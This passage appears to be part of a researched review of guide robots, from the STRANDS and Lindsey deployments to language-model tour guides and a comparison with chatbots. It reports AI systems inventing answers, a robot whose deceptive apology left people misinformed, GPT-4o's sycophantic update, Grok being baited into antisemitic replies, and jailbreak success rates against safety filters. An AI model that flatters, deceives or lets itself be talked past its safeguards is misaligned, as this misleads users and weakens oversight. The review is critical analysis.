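Lindsey's software came partly from STRANDS, a European project that put robots in a care home in Vienna and in offices that a security firm guarded. In the care home they guided visitors, displayed the menu and accompanied walking therapy. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes a target of 15 days without a breakdown in 2014 and 30 days in 2015. In *Sobi* (2021), Stuede, Westermann and colleagues applied the same measures to a guide robot of that name, which patrolled one floor of a university building in Hannover.

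| Deployment | Distance | Longest lifetime | Share of permitted time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 28 km | 7 days 3 hours | 39% |
| Security, 2014 | 21 km | 6 days 19 hours | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 23 km | 15 days 6 hours | 54% |
| Security, 2015 | 44 km | 28 days | 51% |
| Lindsey, 2019 | 299 km | 26 days 11 hours | 74% |
| Sobi, 12 working days | 67 km | 3 days 19 hours | 69% |

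The Lincoln team does not say whether its lifetime figure of 26 days is the longest run or the average. Either way, the 103 days must have included at least three unplanned interruptions.

A system's lifetime ends only when it fails for good or needs expert help that the robot did not request. Help that someone on site can easily give does not end it. In the two 2015 STRANDS deployments, which totalled 62 days, the robots tried 2,288 times to recover from navigation failures, or about 37 times a day. Of these attempts, 900 succeeded, meaning that the robot then went a minute or a metre without failing again. On carpet, where the robot tried to free itself by driving harder, only 16 of 263 attempts worked. A lifetime of a month can therefore include several failures every working hour.

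Most runs in 2014 ended because the team's own software crashed or locked up. In 2015, runs more often ended because of problems with USB drivers, power cables and networks, and one ended when a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

Distance records can mislead in the opposite way, because a long total can come from many short runs. Carnegie Mellon's four CoBot robots covered 1,006 kilometres in three years, nearly nine times as far as the STRANDS robots. But Hawes and colleagues calculate that the CoBots took 3,199 runs averaging 23 minutes, because they could not charge themselves. The STRANDS robots averaged more than two days a run.

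### An airport and a mall

Other European trials were shorter than their publicity suggested. SPENCER, a robot 193 centimetres tall and weighing 250 kilograms, read transfer passengers' boarding passes at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and led them from gate B28 to C36. International Airport Review's *Examining the use of robotics in airport customer service* (2016) reports that glass, changing light, dense crowds and shops that changed their layout during the day overwhelmed it in December 2015. An improved version succeeded in March 2016, and the project manager called the whole project "a tremendous success" in Örebro University's *Spencer*. An operator with a remote emergency button was present throughout the tests. The trial showed that a robot could guide passengers under supervision, but it could hardly have shown what they would do if an unsupervised robot took them to the wrong gate.

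Pepper, a humanoid made by SoftBank, came closer to a long deployment. After short visits in 2018 and 2019, a version began a three-month stay at the Ideapark mall in Lempäälä, Finland, in September 2019, where it chatted, played quizzes and gave directions, according to *MuMMER* (2019). CORDIS's *Humanoid robots could help reboot the shopping mall experience* reports that it ran for 14 weeks, several hours a day, next to the mall's information desk. The people involved were broadly positive when the team surveyed them, although the robot had trouble with language and vision and was "technically limited".

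### When the novelty wears off

*Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* (2023) describes a robot that recommended wine in a small supermarket for fourteen weeks, long enough for regular customers to get used to it. Most of the people who talked to it were not there to buy wine. The questionnaires were favourable, but people's behaviour suggested a very different opinion, so the survey is poor evidence that customers kept using the robot. Its designers suspected a novelty effect.

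The first hours of a deployment therefore predict the rest poorly. For *Hello Pepper, May I Tickle You?*, researchers took Pepper to a mall for one day. Children quickly surrounded it once they saw others, especially adults, using it, and adults asked what useful things it could do. Nobody could tell from one day which of them would come back to it. In *Monitoring the Acceptance of a Social Service Robot in a Shopping Mall*, Niemelä, Arvola and Aaltonen planned to follow customers' attitudes for three years to find out.

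Novelty affects trust as well as attendance. People who stop to tickle a robot are not relying on it, and a crowd of them can make it hard to notice the few who want directions. If these people lose interest after a month, total use falls but the share of users who act on the robot's answers rises. The risk of overtrust could therefore grow even as use declines, and the published logs are too coarse to rule this out.

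### Failures that visitors notice

Regular users can learn from a robot's mistakes only if they notice them. Suppose a robot gives correct directions 70% of the time and a commuter notices one wrong answer in three. The commuter counts the other wrong answers as correct, so the robot seems right 90% of the time. That is above the 83% needed in the earlier example, so this commuter would keep following the robot even though it slows them down. In general, if a robot's accuracy is *p* and people notice a share *s* of its errors, its apparent accuracy is 1 − *s*(1 − *p*).

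A guide robot can fail by staying silent, giving a wrong answer or route, getting stuck or colliding. Visitors easily notice silence but may not know its cause, and may blame the noise, their accent or their own slowness with the screen. Most people who got nothing useful from Robovie at the Japanese station walked off. A robot can also fall silent because of a problem elsewhere. Sobi sent speech to Google's online services and had no offline substitute, so it could not have conversed without an internet connection.

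A wrong answer is the hardest failure to notice, because people usually ask about things they don't know. In a trial of Sobi with 12 people, the software often misheard the place someone wanted or did not know it. Those users could tell, because the robot showed the place and the route on a map. A visitor who asks how old a pot is has no similar way to check the answer. In *Conversations with Andrea* (2025), a museum test of an android, visitors who knew ChatGPT worried that the robot might tell them untruths, but being suspicious in general is not enough to spot a particular false statement.

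Visitors discover that a robot has taken a wrong route only on arrival, and only if they had a particular destination. On a museum tour, almost any stop will seem intended. A robot that has lost its position can drive down the wrong one of two similar corridors, or stop at the wrong case and describe an object that isn't in it, which visitors may notice if they look. *Tour guide robot* describes how R1, a humanoid that guided visitors in two Italian museums, checks for this error. Its software compares the position it gets from laser readings with the distance the wheels have turned, and counts the disagreements. When the count exceeds a set number, the robot stops and calls the operator, so visitors notice a failure they might otherwise have missed.

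Getting stuck was by far the most common failure in the STRANDS logs, and it is obvious to everyone who sees it. But a robot trapped between two chairs gives visitors evidence about its steering, not about what it says, which museum staff may have written. Lee and See argue that trust should be specific to a function, so how well a robot steers is a bad reason to either trust or distrust its descriptions of the exhibits.

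A person bumped by a robot will notice, but often cannot tell who was at fault. At Expo.02 it was typically the visitor. When a robot lightly touches a glass case, its bumper sensor may register the contact without anyone noticing. Because of these sensors, robots detect collisions better than any other failure. They are also fairly good at detecting that they are stuck or that a program has crashed. No monitor on Sobi or the STRANDS robots checked whether an answer was true. The engineering that makes long runs possible therefore deals mostly with failures that visitors could see anyway, and does not address the ones most likely to cause overtrust.

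### How robots get going again

Sobi's software requested human help only after its own remedies had failed. If the robot could find no path, it waited and tried again, then backed up, and finally messaged a list of supervisors. It waited 194 times, backed up 41 times and messaged supervisors 5 times. If it had lost its position, it turned slowly on the spot to look for landmarks, which worked in 64 of 76 cases. In the other 12, it restarted the program that estimates its position and turned again, and 4 of those cases ended in a request to a supervisor. Each message contained a link through which the supervisor could drive the robot remotely or mark its place on a map, usually in under a minute. All nine requests succeeded.

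Stuede and colleagues also had to step in four times without a request. Twice a software error kept the robot from setting off for its charging station, once its programs kept restarting each other, and once it missed the dock and shut down. The team now has a poster full of pictures and text above the charger, so the robot has plenty to recognise as it leaves.

Asking people nearby for help takes even fewer resources. CoBots had no arms, so they asked people to operate the lift for them. Stephanie Rosenthal, Manuela Veloso and Anind Dey studied such requests in the same building and found that several occupants were willing to help but often busy, and that an available helper was not always near the robot. They therefore had the robot plan routes past people who were likely to be available. The STRANDS robots could not drive while a bumper was pressed in, so they asked passers-by for a push,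 in speech and on the screen, until somebody moved them. This resolved the problem in 177 of 325 attempts.

Lindsey makes similar requests of museum visitors. When a robot asks one visitor for a shove, everyone watching may learn that shoving is allowed, as visitors at Expo.02 learned from the staff. But the request is quite good for trust, because it shows people what the robot cannot do.

### Apologies, explanations and warnings

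Most experiments on recovery have tested what a robot should say after a mistake. Min Kyung Lee, who analysed the conversations of the Pittsburgh receptionist, led an influential one in 2010, *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*. In an online survey, 317 people read about a robot that brought someone the wrong drink. The mistake badly damaged their opinion of the robot and the service, but less so if the robot had warned beforehand that the task might be hard for it, or if afterwards it apologised, offered compensation or gave the customer another option. People who wanted a good relationship with those who served them responded best to the apology, while those who mainly wanted the job done responded best to compensation.

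These results are about opinions. The participants imagined a customer, risked nothing, and never had to decide whether to accept the next drink from the robot. An apology gives no information about whether the next drink will be right.

In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner measured people's decisions about whether to follow a robot again after it had guided them badly. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, the robot apologised, promised to do better or gave a reason to trust it. None of these helped straight after the mistake, but each could win people back if the robot used it later, when it asked them to follow it again. This timing can help repair trust, but it also carries a risk, because a bad robot can promise to do better as easily as a good one. Among the children who played the word-guessing game, apologies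 also prolonged trust in a robot that kept making mistakes.

A robot's apologies and explanations become less effective as it keeps failing. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, people worked with a robot that failed several times and each time apologised, denied the error, explained it or promised to improve. None of the four responses fully restored its trustworthiness, and denial did worst. This is mildly reassuring, because people ought to stop trusting an unreliable robot however well it speaks. But participants could see every failure, and in a station many would go unnoticed.

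*Lying About Lying* (2023), by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Howard, tested how well a robot could regain trust after a lie. People drove a dying friend to hospital in a simulation, and a robot assistant warned them to keep to the speed limit because it had detected police ahead. There were no police, and on arrival the robot gave one of several replies. None restored trust completely, but a bare "I am sorry" did better than the apologies that admitted the deceit. A likely reason is that people took the false warning for a malfunction, and the short apology didn't correct them. Once people knew that the robot had lied, explaining why worked best. The most successful reply therefore left people misinformed, which makes it a bad model for a guide robot even if it raises satisfaction scores.

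A repair is suitable if it leads people to rely on the robot when it is right and go elsewhere when it is wrong. A specific warning can do this. Suppose a station robot is right 90% of the time on the 80% of questions it handles well, and 40% of the time on the rest. It is then right 80% of the time overall, and a visitor who always follows it loses an average of 0.4 minutes per request in the earlier example. If the robot instead says "I'm not sure, please ask at the desk" for the difficult questions, and visitors do so, they save 0.8 minutes on each of the other questions, or an average of 0.64 minutes per request. This requires no improvement in the robot's answers, but it depends on the robot identifying the difficult questions. A general notice that it sometimes makes mistakes would not have this effect.

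An explanation such as "I misheard you because of the train" is useful if true, because the passenger then knows to repeat the question. But an explanation that people can't check, like those of the evacuation robots, may persuade them even when it is wrong. Offering another option, such as a printed map or a second route, helps whether or not people believe the robot, because they can compare the options. Fetching staff is the strongest remedy, since a person then gives the answer. The experiments have mostly not tested how these last two remedies affect reliance. Apologies and compensation have the most evidence, but it concerns liking and forgiveness rather than reliance.

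### The people who keep a robot working

A week of robot tours at the University of Nottingham's gallery in July 2024 took about a year to arrange, according to *Please Follow Me to the Next Stop* (Reyes-Cruz, Boudouraki and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first met the museum's representatives in June 2023. Managers visited their laboratory before allowing a trial in the gallery while it was closed to the public, and two curators wrote a 15-minute tour of an exhibition about a chain of chemists. The rooms had to be mapped while empty, because the commercially made Temi robot would have recorded passing visitors as permanent obstacles. The ethics committee asked how the team would protect bystanders from the robot's cameras, and approved the study after six revisions, two days before it opened.

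A researcher always stood by to intervene while the robot was running. By the last two days, gallery staff could switch it on, explain it to visitors, send it back to its starting point and step in when it stopped. One attendant said that the robot made the job more fun after three months of the same exhibition and did not make them fear for their role. Managers had worried more, mainly because the exhibits belonged to someone else.

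The staff had better grounds for trusting the robot than most visitors did. An attendant said she trusted it because she had watched the mapping and the tests. Some visitors tested the robot themselves by walking in front of it to see whether it would stop. In a log this would look the same as the obstruction that earlier teams complained about, but it is a sensible way for a stranger to learn whether a robot is safe to walk near, though not whether its tour is accurate.

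R1 needed similar attention in Italy, where it spent two weeks in each museum and setup took most of the first week. Nourbakhsh's group had already argued, in *The Design of a Highly Reliable Robot for Unmediated Museum Interaction*, that a museum robot must fail rarely and be easy for staff to return to service. Published statistics don't measure the second condition. If a guard frees a robot from behind a bench every afternoon, the robot's official lifetime keeps growing and the guard's work isn't recorded. *A Social Robot in a Shopping Mall* (2019) recommends that mall and shop employees help design a robot's tasks, because the robot will change their own work.

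Few of these deployments ended because visitors rejected the robot. SPENCER's last test at Schiphol came in the final month of a three-year grant. Pepper's stay in Finland was the final goal of a European project, according to CORDIS, and the Nottingham tours stopped when the exhibition closed. A grant-funded robot needs someone to take it over when the money runs out, and that person has to be able to run it without the engineers. Lindsey outlasted its planned three years and was still giving tours in August 2023. Participants in a workshop reviewing the project stressed that the museum needed more training before it could tailor the robot's tours.

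## From 2023: guide robots with language models, and what carries over to chatbots

Lindsey and the museum guides before it mostly recited text that staff had written or approved. In 2023 engineers began connecting guide robots to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which compose a new answer to each question. The robot maker Boston Dynamics used one to have Spot, its four-legged robot, show people around the company's headquarters. When someone asked Spot who its parents were, it led them to a display of older robots, a response nobody had scripted. It also wrongly told people that the company's warehouse robot was for yoga.

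### What changes when a guide answers freely

A language model writes an answer in small pieces, choosing each one by how likely it is to follow the text so far, which includes the visitor's question and any notes from the designers. If the notes contain the answer, the model will usually repeat it. If they don't, the most likely continuation may still be a confident sentence, unless training or instructions have made a refusal more likely. A false answer therefore sounds much like a true one. Robovie had a similar problem when it misheard a passenger and gave fluent directions to the wrong place, but it could choose from only 38 places.

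A guide robot with a language model generates its answers when visitors ask, so curators can't check them in advance as they can a recording. If each answer is right 95% of the time and a visitor hears four, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or 81%. In a museum where 200 people a day use the robot, about 37 of them would hear at least one false answer.

Designers can limit the risk by leaving the model less to make up. *CLIO* (2025) describes a tour robot whose language model turns a written script into a sequence of speech and gestures, with a laser pointer to show people where to look. If the model keeps to the script, most of its mistakes will be about where to point and when.

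Visitors can also argue with a language model, which they couldn't do with a recording. The model receives both its operator's rules and the visitor's words as text, and people can get such robots to break their rules by talking to them. Most visitors won't try, but the possibility will probably attract some who want to test the robot's limits.

### Alter-Ego in Genoa

The maritime museum trial in *Next-Gen Museum Guides* used Alter-Ego, a mobile robot with two arms and a humanlike upper body, at the Galata Museo del Mare in Genoa. Google's software transcribed what visitors said, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the replies. At each new area, the system gave the model notes on the paintings there, the conversation so far and a list of the areas already seen. The model could also send the robot to another area or end the tour.

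In *One Robot, Many Minds*, Garello, Cocchella and colleagues (2025) explain why they stopped having the robot approach passers-by. Many visitors were tired from a long visit and spoke different languages, and the team could collect only spontaneous remarks. The team then recruited 34 Italian adults through a mailing list, paid them and gave them a free ticket. Each participant had to follow the robot through two areas and could go on to five more.

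On average, participants visited 5.7 areas and spent 19 minutes with the robot. A typical Lindsey tour lasted three minutes, but Lindsey's visitors had not agreed to take part in a study. The team has complete transcripts for 31 people, because network failures and flat batteries left the other three incomplete.

| What happened to a question | Average per visitor | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
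| The robot gave a satisfactory answer | 3.71 | 51% |
| The robot replied that it lacked the information | 2.25 | 31% |
| The robot did not understand | 1.26 | 17% |

The three rows add up to 7.22 of the 7.29 questions that the average visitor asked, which leaves about two questions across all 31 conversations. The paper has no category for fluent wrong answers, so either the robot hardly ever gave one or the researchers counted some of them as satisfactory. The paper describes correct answers as those that responded to participants satisfactorily, and mentions no check against the museum's records. The count is therefore good evidence of how often the robot visibly failed, but weak evidence of how often it was wrong.

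The frequent refusals are encouraging. When someone asked for the most beautiful ocean liner ever built, the robot replied that it didn't know and suggested asking the staff. Specific warnings like this help people decide when to rely on a robot. They may also have lowered participants' ratings of its competence, which fell from 5.66 to 5.39 on a seven-point scale. Over the same visit, participants' sense of closeness to the robot rose from 2.26 to 3.03. People can grow fonder of a robot while thinking it less capable, so a survey of how much visitors liked a guide is weak evidence of whether they would believe it.

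Noise was still a problem, as it had been for Robovie. The team counted one failure of understanding for every three visitors in the two noisiest areas, where exhibits played sound, and one for every 17 in the quiet Port of Genoa area.

Some participants asked the robot personal questions, such as which painting was its favourite, or copied its way of speaking. One took its arm movements as signs that it had understood. Several expected it to match ChatGPT or other robots and were disappointed. In two cases, an ambiguous phrase led the model to end the tour by mistake. Another participant asked the robot to wait while they looked around alone, which the system was not designed to do. None of the reported themes involves insults or attempts to break the robot's rules, but the participants were paid volunteers who had signed a consent form.

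### What shaped the ratings

Half the participants knew in advance that they would meet a robot, and the other half found out on arrival. This made no significant difference to the ratings overall, so Garello and colleagues looked for differences between kinds of people. Participants aged about 18 rated the robot 88 out of 100 if it surprised them and 72 if they had expected it. At about 43 the pattern reversed, with 69 for the surprised and 84 for the forewarned. (These are estimates from fitted lines, not averages of people of exactly those ages.)

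Prior experience with robots also mattered. People with little experience rated the robot's warmth at 5.49 out of 7 when they had not expected it and 4.27 when they had. The paper's discussion mistakenly reports the opposite, that they rated the robot as warmer when the team had announced it.

None of these four significant results is secure. The paper lists 18 measures, so if the researchers tested each for an effect of age and of experience, they ran 36 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results on average, and four or more about one time in ten. Because the measures overlap, the probability of four or more is higher than that.

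The measure closest to reliance was a set of questions about whether the robot's information was accurate and trustworthy. Surprised participants averaged 5.21 and forewarned ones 5.60, but the difference was not significant. Neither age nor experience with robots had a significant effect. With 34 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

### Invented answers about rocks

A study with remote visitors found the kind of error that the Genoa table leaves out. In *NarraGuide*, Hu, Sato and colleagues (2025) sent a robot around a geology museum while 20 people watched through its camera and talked to it. The robot used GPT-4, with notes on all 68 exhibits that the researchers had compiled from the museum's guidebooks and labels. Most participants had 20 minutes to explore.

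Eleven of the 20 participants said they trusted what the robot told them. Two participants believed it had recognised a coloured rock they pointed to and answered their question about it, but the model had made the answer up. Some people trusted the robot because they knew no geology, and one said its answers felt right. Participants with professional experience in the field found its knowledge basic. Several people noticed inaccuracies but were satisfied anyway.

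Participants also mostly went where the robot suggested, accepting an average of 2.9 suggestions each and rejecting 0.9. This reliance was harmless, since a bad suggestion led at worst to a dull exhibit. One participant liked the robot because asking a human guide simple questions might seem stupid or bothersome: "With a robot, I don't have to worry about that." People may therefore ask a machine more questions, including those whose answers they are least able to judge.

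### Stations and airports in 2026

Transport operators have started using such guides with passengers, mostly in short trials. Malay Mail (2026) describes Olly, a humanoid 1.27 metres tall that Singapore's Land Transport Authority tested at Little India station from 31 August to 11 September 2026. It answered questions and led commuters to exits between 10am and noon on weekdays, a total of 20 hours. RHINO operated for more than twice as long over six days in 1997. The authority chose a station with a simple layout, and Tabla reports that a team of officers was to follow the robot closely at all times.

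Reporters tried the robot on the first day. CNA's *Robot guide Olly stumbles on some directions, gets others right* (2026) found that it gave smooth directions to exits but mixed up one destination. Officers were a few steps behind, so a confused commuter could ask one of them. Commuters would lose that safeguard if the authority later let the robot work alone.

During a week-long trial in Osaka, the robot stood in front of the ticket gates at Umeda Station and could use about 60 languages. News On Japan describes a passenger who asked it for a good takoyaki restaurant and was glad that it "properly recommended a well-known restaurant". The passenger evidently knew the answer already and was testing the robot, as people had tested Robovie with questions about the vending machine.

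Other airports and museums use people or screens for part of the work. All Nippon Airways is extending a service in which staff at Kansai airport support passengers at regional airports through "newme" robots (Falconer, 2026, *ANA and avatarin roll out remote passenger support using ‘newme’ robots*). Boston's Logan airport has a life-size animated figure named Amelia that talks with passengers in several languages (Falconer, 2026, *Boston Logan introduces Amelia*). In *Robot-Assisted Group Tours for Blind People* (2026), a trained member of museum staff led each tour during opening hours, and the researchers controlled the assisting robot's movements remotely.

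News reports of these services describe what the machines can do and what passengers thought of them, but not how many answers were wrong or where people went afterwards.

### Humanoids that hurt children

The guide robots of the 1990s and 2000s moved on wheels and had hardly any way to strike a person. Humanoids have legs and arms, and the injuries on record come mainly from shows. Hu (2026), in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two cases. One happened in November 2025, when a kindergarten group visited the science museum in Xiangyang. Staff demonstrating a robot misjudged the safe distance, and it kicked a five-year-old girl on the upper lip. The museum and the family settled more than nine months later.

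The second happened in March 2026 at a mall in Linyi, where four humanoids were performing martial arts on a stage. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but children climbed over to touch the robots, and a robot's leg struck a boy. The rental company said the robots could not quickly stop a movement once they had received the command. In June, a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration. Engineers described the robot as working "as intended", according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026).

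These children seem to have been curious rather than abusive, and curiosity was enough to put them in danger. Children in Osaka had behaved far worse towards Robovie, which could not hit them. The designers of these shows relied on children to stay behind a rope, although Burgard and colleagues had concluded in Bonn that a robot's safety must not depend on cooperation. A rope is particularly poor protection if the robot can't stop. If a kicking sequence takes three seconds to finish and a child runs at two metres a second, the child can cover six metres before it ends, so the rope would have to be more than six metres from the robot.

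Stopping a humanoid safely is also harder than stopping a wheeled robot. If someone cuts the power to Robox, it stands still. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so an emergency stop that cuts its power may make it fall on the child the stop was meant to protect.

Hu interviewed a former operator who said that a quick learner could master the common models in an hour or two, and no licence is required. An engineer, Zhou Di, pointed out that many shows keep the robots at full force and range of movement to look impressive, and recommended solid barriers around any kicking or arm-swinging. China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025, and one forecast put it at 10 billion for 2026. Nobody has published how many performances take place, so the injury rate is unknown, and insurers have almost no past claims from which to set a price.

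The use of robots to answer questions in stations is converging with their use to perform stunts such as spinning kicks. On 3 December 2026 a humanoid walked down crowded Fifth Avenue in New York, according to Digital Journal's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026).

### Limits that words can't reach

People test a chatbot's limits much as visitors tested RHINO's. In Bonn, the collision software enforced the virtual obstacles by the stairs no matter how clever or persistent visitors were. A guide robot with a language model can work the same way if the model only outputs a requested destination and ordinary software controls which places the robot may enter.

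Chatbots can have the same protection for actions. If a chatbot can book train tickets, ordinary software can cap the price, whatever the model outputs. What a chatbot says is much harder to limit, because nobody can mark off all harmful sentences as the Bonn team marked off a staircase. The nearest equivalent is a second model that reads the conversation and blocks some of it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in early 2025 that such filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around its safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test.

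That is a large improvement, but the filter still classifies words and sometimes gets them wrong. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but a person at home can keep trying as long as they like without anyone waiting for a turn.

Limits that come only from the model's training are weaker still. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This matters a great deal for a chatbot that someone talks to every night, but hardly at all for a guide robot, whose tours last minutes.

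### Provocation and flattery

RHINO's horn gave people a reason to block the robot again. A chatbot's reaction can reward provocation in the same way, especially in public. For about 16 hours in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, ran on outdated instructions to match the tone of posts and keep its replies engaging. Like the children in the Osaka mall, users had an audience as they baited Grok into antisemitic replies, including praise of Hitler, and shared them.

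Private conversations lack this audience unless someone posts a screenshot, so people probably provoke chatbots for show less often. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. This resembles the robot Shelly withdrawing into its shell, except that a Claude user can start a new conversation at once.

Minerva's reward for drawing people close favoured whatever pleased them at the moment, whether or not it was good for them. This is the mechanism that chatbots share most directly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.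 Its usual tests and trials with users had looked good, and although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, OpenAI released it anyway.

The consequences differ because Minerva's rewards affected only its face and sounds, whereas ChatGPT's affected what it told people. Users can't easily correct flattery by rating answers. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right in a personal quarrel and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated the flattering answers as better, so a system that learns from such ratings will learn to flatter.

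### Calling a person

Customer-service chatbots, like Robovie, hand difficult conversations to a person, and companies have had the same problem keeping enough staff available. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

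General chatbots also have to recognise when to call someone, but for far more people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. If a trained person spent 15 minutes with each, the company would need about 7,500 people working 40-hour weeks.

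Rare cases are also hard to pick out. A detector as accurate as Robovie's rules, which caught 84.7% of cases and raised false alarms on 4.7% of the rest, would flag about 1 million of the 1.2 million users in danger, but also 37.5 million who were not. Only about one flag in 38 would be correct. OpenAI's detection is presumably much better than Robovie's rules, but even a false alarm rate of 0.5% would produce 4 million mistaken flags a week.

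A robot's operator can at least hear the person and talk to them through the robot. A chatbot company usually doesn't know where its user is or who is nearby, so it mostly shows a crisis line number.

The public seems to accept this division of labour. For *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026) put up posters at a five-day event in Karlsruhe and asked passers-by what robots should do in four situations. In the 65 notes they left, people favoured immediate action when a child ran into traffic, but for a scuffle at school they preferred that the robot watch, warn or call an adult. The cases were imaginary, so a slow answer had no consequences, and a chatbot often can't tell which kind of case it is in.

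### Fluent answers

The people who followed a robot through smoke had little information beyond what it gave them, and people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject are in a similar position. Of the lessons that carry over to chatbots, this one has the best support. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

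In an experiment with 308 people the same year, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on a chatbot's correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Explanations also made people more likely to follow a robot in the simulated evacuations. The finding on sources suggests that guide robots could reduce reliance on wrong answers by saying which label or catalogue an answer comes from. A doubtful visitor could then check it, and in a museum the label is often nearby.

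These experiments gave people questions with known answers, so the researchers could count errors. Teams that deploy guide robots have rarely done this. But the participants didn't need the answers outside the experiment. Someone who asks about a medicine may check more carefully, or may be too worried to check.

### Children alone with a chatbot

Children hugged Robovie in a laboratory but kicked it in a mall. Chatbot use is more like the laboratory, since a child usually sits alone with a machine that is patient, polite and ready to talk. Findings that children confide in robots and hesitate to correct them are therefore more likely to apply to chatbots than findings that groups attack robots. Chatbots are riskier in one respect, because no experimenter is in the next room.

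Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 2025. Of these, 72% had used AI companions, meaning chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend or a character. Among those aged 13 and 14, 27% trusted the companions' advice, compared with 20% of older teenagers. This fits the finding that middle-school pupils trusted chatbots they had built themselves more than the chatbots' quality warranted. But the difference is small, and most teenagers in both groups didn't report trusting the advice.

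In November 2025, Character.AI, which hosts chatbots that play characters, stopped allowing users under 18 to hold open-ended conversations. This limit is enforced outside the conversation, but it works only as well as the company can tell which users are children. The attendants in Lincoln, by contrast, could see a school class coming and close part of the gallery to Lindsey.

### Bodies, bystanders and scale

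A body makes some failures easier to see. People notice when a robot is stuck behind a bench, while a chatbot without accurate information still produces a well-written paragraph. A body may also give a robot more influence over people. Wilma Bainbridge's experiment with the books suggested that people obey a robot in the room more readily than one on a screen. If so, research on chatbots may understate how far people would follow the same model in a humanoid robot. Amelia, a life-size figure on a screen, falls between a chatbot and a humanoid robot, and an airport could compare all three.

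Bystanders encourage mischief with guide robots, but they also correct the robots' mistakes, as when a museum guard overhears a wrong answer or a commuter points out the right exit. Someone who consults a chatbot in private has no bystanders to do either. GPT-4o's flattery came to light quickly partly because users posted examples, which let other people see its answers as bystanders would.

People who use a machine repeatedly have more chances to learn how reliable it is, provided they notice its errors. They can also form habits and attachments that a ten-minute tour can't produce. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks in 2025 and found that those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show which came first. Researchers worry that people will lose interest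 in guide robots, whereas the concern with chatbots is closer to overuse.

The largest difference between guide robots and chatbots is scale. A mistake in RHINO's hand-drawn map affected one robot in one museum, but the GPT-4o update reached hundreds of millions of people within days. A flaw that harms one user in 100,000 would probably never appear in a trial of 34 people, but would harm 8,000 of 800 million users. Guide robots are starting to share this weakness, because many now use the same few commercial models. Alter-Ego used an OpenAI model, and the Umeda robot used a Google model. Unless the operator keeps the robot on a fixed version of its model, a robot that passed its tests in spring may give different answers by autumn, even if the museum has changed nothing.

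### The rules in December 2026

The law treats talking machines and moving machines separately, and a guide robot is both.

| Rule | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Since 2 February 2025 | No AI that seriously harms people by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since 2 August 2026 | People must know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
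| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | Since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure, suicide-prevention procedures and extra protection for minors |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | New safety rules, including for machines that learn; the 2006 directive applies until then |

The EU has delayed the AI Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system kept its original date, but it has an exception for cases where this is obvious, which will often apply to a metal robot with a screen for a face. The duty also doesn't require an operator to reveal that a person is speaking through the robot, so other rules, such as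 those on personal data, would have to cover a hidden operator like Robovie's.

Article 50 also requires operators to tell people about systems that infer emotions from their faces or voices. If a museum in the EU used a robot that estimates from its camera whether visitors look engaged, as Lindsey did, this rule might apply.

California's law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, its operator must disclose that it isn't one. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it almost certainly doesn't cover a robot that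 gives directions in a station, but it might cover a museum character that remembered returning children and chatted about their lives.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to the lesson from Bonn. Under it, a machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must also consider the stress a machine may cause people who share a space with it, and an independent body must assess safety functions that rely on machine learning. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new product liability directive that covers software. Under that directive, a court can presume a defect if the case is too technical for an injured person to prove one without excessive difficulty.

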